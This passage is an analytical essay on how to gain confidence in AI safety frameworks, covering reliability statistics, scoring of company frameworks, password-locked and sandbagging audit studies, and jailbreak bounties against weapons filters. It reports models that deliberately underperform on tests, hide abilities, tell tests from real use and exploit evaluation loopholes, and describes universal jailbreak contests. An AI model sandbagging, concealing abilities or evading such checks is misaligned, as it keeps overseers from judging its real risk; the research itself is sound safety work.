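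In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system is extremely reliable. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer had no earlier beliefs about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to be observed running without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

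An observer can start with a more favourable belief, but then nearly all of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who needs even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. This person essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

A company's record of success gives only limited assurance about its next attempt. If a way of building systems has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer initially considered all success rates equally likely, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. With no attempts, the formula gives 50%, which reflects only the observer's starting assumption.

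Common faults tend to appear first, so the faults that remain after testing are mostly rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing can easily miss a fault like that, which can then appear in service.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

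Butler and Finelli also examined the most promising solution, which is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together in only about three of every trillion runs. But programmers working separately make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce.

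Testers can miss this kind of dependence for a long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts about three joint failures in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is one in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

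The best-known modern version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which applies it to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than people, reliably showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same fleet.

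Waymo has since driven nearly the first of those distances, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But it did so largely by carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before it released its cars. Even a record that long is evidence only about similar conditions, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the data because the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped.

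Lesser accidents are much easier to study because they are more common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 25%. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An AI developer could likewise learn more by counting frequent small failures, such as disabled filters or unread alerts, than by waiting for a catastrophe.

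Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that how low a failure rate an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence. They were correcting readers who took the 1993 papers to mean that nobody could ever show a rate below some fixed number, such as 1 in 10,000. By 2011, cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, and they thought the main doubt was now whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the results, could be trusted. AI evaluations have the same difficulty. If the prompts fail to bring out a model's full ability, a developer who runs the test 10,000 times overnight will get the same wrong answer every time.

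A safety framework arguably doesn't need to meet aviation's standards, since thresholds fire rarely and a response that worked 99 times out of 100 would be a considerable achievement. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 firings without a failure to show even that level of reliability, and no AI developer will have that many.

### Where AI development breaks the assumptions

All of these calculations treat the trials as repetitions of the same thing, but successive AI models differ. Littlewood and Strigini noticed this problem with ordinary software. Past products are evidence about a new one only if it belongs to the same population, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs were. If safeguards have kept novices from building known weapons, that may therefore show little about how well they would stop a funded team of experts with a more capable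 model.

The frameworks also change. Anthropic's threshold for automated research had three different wordings within 2026. Littlewood and Strigini would want a safety-critical program to run for a long time after a change before they trusted it as much as they had previously, because a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. If we applied that standard strictly to safety frameworks, the count of successful demands would go back to zero whenever a company rewrote the response.

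Evaluations also share blind spots. Suppose three teams test a model and each would catch 90% of crossings. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one crossing in 1,000. If they use similar prompts and similar ideas of what a dangerous task looks like, the figure could be as high as 1 in 10. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams that never speak to each other may fail together because some cases are harder than others. A model that hides its ability, as Astra could when its testers pushed it to, would be a hard case for every team.

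Rising capability may be the most serious problem. The earlier example gave every model the same 10% chance of having crossed the threshold. Suppose instead that the first nine models each had a 1% chance, because they were much weaker, and the tenth has a 50% chance. If all ten evaluations again report no crossing, the probability that the newest model has crossed is 29%, compared with about 5% in the earlier example. The first nine models were very unlikely to cross, so their results provide almost no evidence about either the evaluator or the tenth model.

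### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who have to approve a system despite its short record have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a more careful way to combine that record with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one for a procedure that has never run. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and takes the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that this result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor supplies more detail.

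For example, an assessor studies a company's planned response and concludes that there is a 70% chance that it fails at most 1 time in 100. The assessor has no view about the other 30%. The company wants to show that the response fails at most 1 time in 10. The least favourable prior puts the 70% at exactly 1 in 100 and the remaining 30% just above 1 in 10, where a response misses the target but still has the best possible chance of passing the trials. After n successes in a row, the assessor's confidence that the response meets the target is

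0.7 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ).

This formula assumes that trials are independent. But trials of a bad response might all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because the company keeps rehearsing the same scenario. The table also shows the results when the assessor cannot rule this out.

| Successful trials in a row | Confidence if trials are independent | Confidence if trials might share one outcome |
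|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 86% | 70% |
| 30 | 98% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99% | 49% |

If the trials are independent, 23 successes are enough for 95% confidence. The exact form of the rule of three would require 29, so the assessor's earlier study of the company counts as about six trials.

In the last column, confidence falls as the successes accumulate. Even a response that fails 1 time in 100 would probably fail at least once in 100 independent trials, so a perfect run starts to look more like one trial repeated 100 times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same effect in a more general model. When the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become more doubtful with every success, and further testing is futile. A company can avoid this by varying its trials enough to justify a claim that they don't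 all depend on the same thing. The assessor does not have to assume complete independence, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues.

The method also requires some confidence that the failure rate is better than the target. Suppose the target is at most 1 failure in 10, and the assessor can say only that there is a 70% chance the response meets it. The least favourable prior would then put the failure rates of good and bad responses just either side of 1 in 10. No number of successes could distinguish them, so confidence would stay at 70%. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the response is probably much better than the target requires, such as the record of similar procedures elsewhere or a close inspection of the tools and staff.

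If a threshold has never fired and nobody has rehearsed the response, the method returns the assessor's 70% unchanged. This is still better than pointing to a record without failures, because the assessor has to publish the number and defend it.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose an assessor is 60% sure that a company's evaluators catch at least 80% of crossings, and has no view on how many they catch otherwise. The least favourable assumption is that they catch exactly 80% in the first case and none in the second, so they would miss 52% of crossings on average. If the next model has a 10% chance of having crossed, the chance of a missed crossing is 5.2%, compared with 1% for an evaluator known to be good. Another release with no reported crossing would make the assessor slightly less sure of the evaluators. To bring the figure down, the company would have to test the evaluators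 on models whose abilities it had already confirmed.

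## Scoring the written frameworks

An assessor who starts out 70% confident in a company's response needs a basis for that figure. The easiest place to look is the framework itself, which anyone can read and grade against a list of good practices.

### How outsiders grade a framework

Researchers began scoring companies' AI safety policies before most frameworks existed. Ahead of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a group of 15 scored the policies against 42 practices in British government guidance. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results, in which no company met more than 82% of the practices.

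*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a fuller method that later work has drawn on. Graders give a framework seven marks from A to F. Two marks, for effectiveness, cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it and whether it allows for mistakes and surprises. Three, for adherence, cover how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence. The last two cover what outsiders can understand and check. The rubric has 21 indicators to make the marks more concrete. For example, a grader judging whether a framework allows for mistakes would look for safety margins, overlapping protections, stress tests and regular revisions.

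The grades can come from a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts, or from a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss each other's anonymous reasons and then grade again. In an audit, the third option, the grader sees confidential documents and talks to key staff. Surveys are cheap but leave little room for discussion, and experts in a Delphi study may adopt the most prominent expert's view rather than the best-argued one. Alaga and colleagues expected inconsistent grades because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. They also considered expert agreement weaker evidence than experiments or case studies. The only grades in their paper are invented ones for five imaginary frameworks.

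### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of real frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". The researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores.

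Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet, so the low totals are unsurprising. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, which is more informative than the totals themselves. The table shows the same comparison for each of the four areas, which count equally towards the total.

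| Area | Median | Highest company score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance scores fairly easily by copying the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. Better risk analysis may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

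The frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Nine also scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for protections against loss of control was 6%.

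Two of the gaps matter especially for thresholds that have never fired. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. Without a target, people could keep disagreeing about whether a response had worked. Commitments to stop were also weak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave only four companies at least 50% for a clear commitment to halt if safeguards fell short. One of the four was xAI, which said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

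Scoring successive versions of a framework also exposes changes that a company has not explained. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of its threshold for automated research. The next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it left those thresholds out of the final framework.

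### How far to trust the scores

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This catches careless mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen the first score is not judging independently. Having two people score separately and then compare results would be a stronger check.

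Even then, raw agreement would overstate how consistent the scorers are, because so many of the scores are low. Suppose two scorers each give 70% of the criteria a score of 10% or less, and they agree on whether a criterion scores that low 80% of the time. If they had assigned low scores at random at the same rate, they would still have agreed 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only moderate agreement.

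The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 finished third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. A company advised by people who know the criteria will naturally write a document that meets them, so the result needn't mean that the scorers were biased. But it suggests that a company could raise its score by improving only the document.

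Sixteen of the 65 highest scores went to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that these companies face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contains a commitment and could not judge the commitment's quality. A company can therefore earn full marks for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high.

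### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Safety frameworks are one of six subjects, and the headings under that subject come from SaferAI. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each heading. The institute publishes the average but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they were split between A and F.

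The table sets the framework grades beside those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, and beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
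| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI's 34% is for the older policy, which still contained that promise. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel as a whole still judged its framework the most detailed. Graders who have only the document must decide whether to reward a strong promise or a believable one. GovAI prefers the believable one, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

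Small changes in these grades mean little. Not every reviewer grades every subject. If four of them graded the frameworks, one reviewer changing a C to a B would raise the average by 0.25, and neighbouring grades are only 0.3 or 0.4 apart. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its average dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute still lists it as a C+ elsewhere in the July report.

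The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades because they show where a company's response might stall after a threshold is crossed. They note that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

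The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a reason for caution about how well frameworks work, though it doesn't grade them. The report, guided by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, states that reliable testing before release has become harder since the first edition in January 2025. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A company that promises to evaluate its models still gets the same credit on paper, even if its evaluations now detect less. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and mentions significant gaps in the evidence.

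### A preparedness score that met a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks, and ranked the United States first. Within months, COVID-19 was spreading around the world, and researchers could check whether countries with high scores had fewer deaths.

At first, countries with higher preparedness scores seemed to have more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with their deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a score that identified well-protected countries should have produced a negative one. For the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment supported by the World Health Organization, the correlation was 0.37. The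 two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so the assessors largely agreed about which countries were prepared, but neither score predicted which countries would avoid deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom reversed as the pandemic went on. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

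Part of the early result came from poor counting. COVID-19 killed at least three times as many people worldwide as official figures showed. Countries with weak surveillance missed more of their deaths, so a country that was good at finding cases could look worse than one that was not. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index's outbreak detection score was the component most consistently linked to deaths missing from the official count.

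Age mattered too, because rich countries tend to have older populations and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. The 2024 study *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports the link between the index and mortality as a ratio, where 1 means no link and a number below 1 means that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. The ratio was 1.03 with reported deaths, 0.93 after correcting for uncounted deaths, and 0.90 after also adjusting for age. The last figure is a modest protective link, but its uncertainty range of 0.81 to 1.00 extends to no link at all. Some doubts about such scores remain, because *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19*, also from 2024, found that the World Health Organization's assessments of 96 countries had limited value for predicting deaths.

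The index probably measured something useful, but its critics were right that a high score guaranteed little. The United States, which ranked first, went on to report more than a million COVID-19 deaths. A score can be informative on average across 100 countries and still be badly wrong about the top-ranked one. Such an error matters more when scoring AI frameworks, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

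The counting problem also applies to AI companies. A company that never checked its filters would not find a gap like the one Anthropic disclosed, so its record would appear better.

### From grades to conduct

Nobody can yet repeat the COVID-19 comparison for AI companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have had thresholds fire, and SaferAI scored them almost identically, so comparing them can't show whether higher-scoring companies respond better.

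For now, scoring is best at finding what a framework lacks. A careful reader can see when it names nobody who can stop a release, sets no target for a safeguard or uses "may" where it could use "will", and the company can then fix the gap. This is worth doing before a threshold is crossed, because outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it never made. Finding a commitment in the framework is much less informative, because the company may not keep it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. An auditor with access to staff and internal records, or an outside reviewer of a particular risk judgement, could discover more, but they would still be predicting how executives will behave when a response becomes expensive.

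Graders could still learn more from the documents than they do now. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that a threshold should be specific enough for "multiple observers with access to the same information" to agree on whether a model has met it. Graders currently judge this by reading the definition. They could instead give several outside experts the same evaluation results, real or invented, and ask each to decide separately whether the model had met the threshold. If the experts disagreed, the threshold would be too vague to work as a trigger, whatever the framework's grade.

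## Controlled tests of detection and safeguards

Experts can agree about evaluation results and still be wrong about the model, because the evaluation may have missed part of what the model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have worded the task badly, left out a useful tool or allowed too few attempts. As Collman and colleagues pointed out, an evaluation therefore sets only a lower bound on ability, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that a model is below a threshold.

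Better tools can greatly improve a model's test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle still assess the risk of misuse, because they only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. Developers have some advantages because they can test a version of the model that has had no safety training, so it won't refuse, and can train it further on the dangerous task. Attackers gain the same advantages if they steal the model's weights, so the reliability of a reassuring evaluation depends on the company's security. *The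 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar techniques but concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

Controlled trials with people have the same limitation. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes one in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave an average score of 25% to the group without Claude and 63%, give or take 13 points, to the group using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the first group's score, or 70%, which is within that margin. It did not repeat the trial for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is only a minimum for that model. This uncertainty didn't affect the safeguards, because Anthropic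 was already applying its ASL-3 protections to both models.

### Known-answer tests

Evaluators can check their methods, as Mayo checked her scales, by trying them on a model that is known to have an ability but does not show it in ordinary tests.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained strong models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the models' full ability through further training, without using the password, and measured how much they had missed by comparing the results with the models' performance when given the password. They did this for five kinds of task, including writing code, solving maths problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

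On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. A locked model trained on a weaker model's examples outperformed the weaker model but never reached its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Researchers who could recognize good answers but not supply them could still often recover most of the ability by rewarding the model's better attempts.

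These results are encouraging about dangers that experts already understand well enough to demonstrate, but less so about a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns work that perhaps a few hundred specialists can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples that don't exist.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test, which is closer to an evaluator's real position. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which future models might do on their own. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two locked and three ordinary, and gave some of them harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which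 were locked. It had 160 person-hours to try without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

After the first 160 hours, the evaluators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had identified one of the two locked models, but they described the other as the only model that should be deployed, and they were more than 90% sure that each of the three ordinary models was locked. Training then exposed the locked model they had missed, but they became less sure about the one they had identified, so they still had only one of the two right. They now classified one ordinary model correctly but still judged the other two to be locked, which brought their score to two out of five.

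At both stages, the evaluators accused a larger share of the ordinary models than of the locked ones, so an accusation was no evidence that a model was hiding anything. But five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for one success in two runs from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that their test offers no statistical guarantee.

The evaluators also ran out of time before they could try training the second locked model on one correct example of the task where they missed it. Later analysis showed that this kind of training brought out the full ability of both locked models. It sometimes improved ordinary models too, which makes it harder to tell whether a model was locked. That matters less for a capability threshold. An attacker who could train the model might get the same result, so the developer needs to know how well it performs after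 such training, whether or not it was locked.

However, the choice of training examples may matter a great deal. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability could unlock others, even when each had its own password. But in the blind test, training on a different task did not bring out the hidden ability. So a developer can't assume that training a model on harmless science questions will show what it could do with dangerous ones.

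Anthropic has run similar exercises to test whether its auditors can find bad behaviour, which is relevant to its threshold for misaligned AI systems. The table compares three of these exercises with the blind test.

| Test | What the evaluators had to find | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training the models | Hidden ability | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Hidden ability | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
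| Anthropic, versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Odd behaviour caused by instructions | 7 of 10 | Not reported |
| Anthropic, versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment | 4 of 4 | Milder problems in all 4 comparison models |
| Anthropic, versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage of the company | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Anthropic's detection rates are much higher, but its auditors had an easier job because the company did not train the sabotaging models to conceal what they were doing. It tried extensively to hide the problem in only one major exercise, which is not in the table, and human investigators found that problem in a small model. By February 2026, Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or on versions of its strongest models. In October, it reported on its safety roadmap that it had done less testing of its alignment arguments with deliberately flawed models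 than it intended, and it retired the goal in its current form.

A good result on one set of models may not carry over to another. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. How hard a model was to audit depended heavily on how it was trained, and results from the easier models often failed to hold for the harder ones. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing its method on both an ordinary locked model and one trained to be harder to unlock.

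A developer could feasibly run a larger blind test to measure, rather than guess, how often its evaluators catch hidden abilities. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 80%, it would need them to examine 14 varied locked models and catch every one. Evaluators with an 80% catch rate would do that only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Taylor and colleagues' evaluators had 48 person-hours per model across both stages. At that rate, 14 locked models and 14 ordinary ones would take about 1,340 hours, or less than a year's work for one person. Building the models would take more time, and the result would apply only to hidden abilities like those in the test.

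### When the tests saturate

Even a well-calibrated evaluator learns little from a saturated test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, developers typically write harder tests when the old ones stop distinguishing between models. By February 2026, Anthropic had fallen behind in writing harder tests for automated research.

Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal test suites. In another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In a third test, the model had to speed up a piece of code, with a 300-fold speedup representing 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new set of tools, more than twice its speedup with the standard ones. High scores on such tests remove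 a reason for saying that a model can't do a researcher's job, though they don't prove that it can. Anthropic conceded that its case for ruling out this ability was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly because of a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks without clear instructions and lacked the context to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so they were probably doing very different work or judging by different standards.

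METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the survey's result became unanimous. Five of the 16 respondents had first given answers other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted only those five, and later reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

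METR had a more serious objection to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same result as sixteen who saw no chance, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, having run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' work. It considered the small sample and the wording lesser problems. Staff read in the opening line that the company would use the survey to rule the higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

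A better survey would not have resolved all of METR's objections. METR argued that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced every researcher, for example by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic considered only full automation in its argument. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, which METR found plausible but wanted Anthropic to justify.

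METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A company doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model, so the same survey would have been a poor basis for that decision.

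METR had objected that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one, because one of the five people the company contacted never answered the question directly. METR wrote a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make two small corrections, disclosing this and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question. It dropped two objections as a result but still judged the evidence inadequate. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested measuring things that might reveal acceleration sooner, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms.

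This was a fairly strong outside check, since METR saw unpublished material and publicly criticized Anthropic. But the pilot's terms let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testers can attack a safeguard directly, without waiting for a model to cross a new threshold. Anthropic has published several such tests of the filters it uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers mainly try to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions.

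For its first bug bounty, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and a prototype of the filters guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To succeed, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight levels from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne, which operated the challenge, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The two contests show why a safeguard that survives one group of testers may still fail against the next, but they don't measure how much better the second group was, because the questions and the system under attack also differed.

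Anthropic later built a stronger version of the filters. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The company reports this as 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. This rate is useful for comparing versions of the filters, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

A safeguard faces a harder test when the testers have better access and more time. Anthropic has also worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it showed these government teams the scores its filters gave their attempts. The teams could tell which attacks were getting closer to succeeding and improve them, which an ordinary user can't do. Anthropic says long collaboration also let outside teams find more complex weaknesses.

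In 2026 Anthropic compared an automated system with human testers who had taken part in bounties against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The system attempted the same eight questions against the same three generations of filters, for a total of 24 contests. It beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

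The 24 results are not independent because each question appears three times. But the system beat the best human entries on all eight questions, which a system no better than those entries would do only about once in 256 tries. Anthropic built the system and judged the comparison itself, so an outside replication would make the result more convincing.

Anthropic can now use an automated system to test a new filter in two days instead of waiting months for a bounty. But if that system can beat the best human entry almost every time, then human testers were missing serious weaknesses, and earlier bounties that ended without a universal jailbreak were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Attackers may eventually have similar systems, though they would lack a company's access to its own filters.

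Faster testing matters because the filters keep changing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately had the filter divert almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. In Anthropic's checks, the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. But the earlier filter withstood attackers partly because it blocked so much, so the narrower one needs its own test.

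### Where controlled tests stop

Paid testers are imperfect substitutes for people who want to cause harm. They work on questions the company has chosen and are paid to report what they find, whereas a real attacker chooses the question and has strong reasons to hide the results. The difference can also make a test look more alarming than it should, because someone who gets detailed answers to eight questions is still far from having a weapon.

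Real attempts at misuse would be better evidence than controlled tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse. But these cases can't show what share of attackers Anthropic's safeguards stop, because the company can count only the attempts it noticed.

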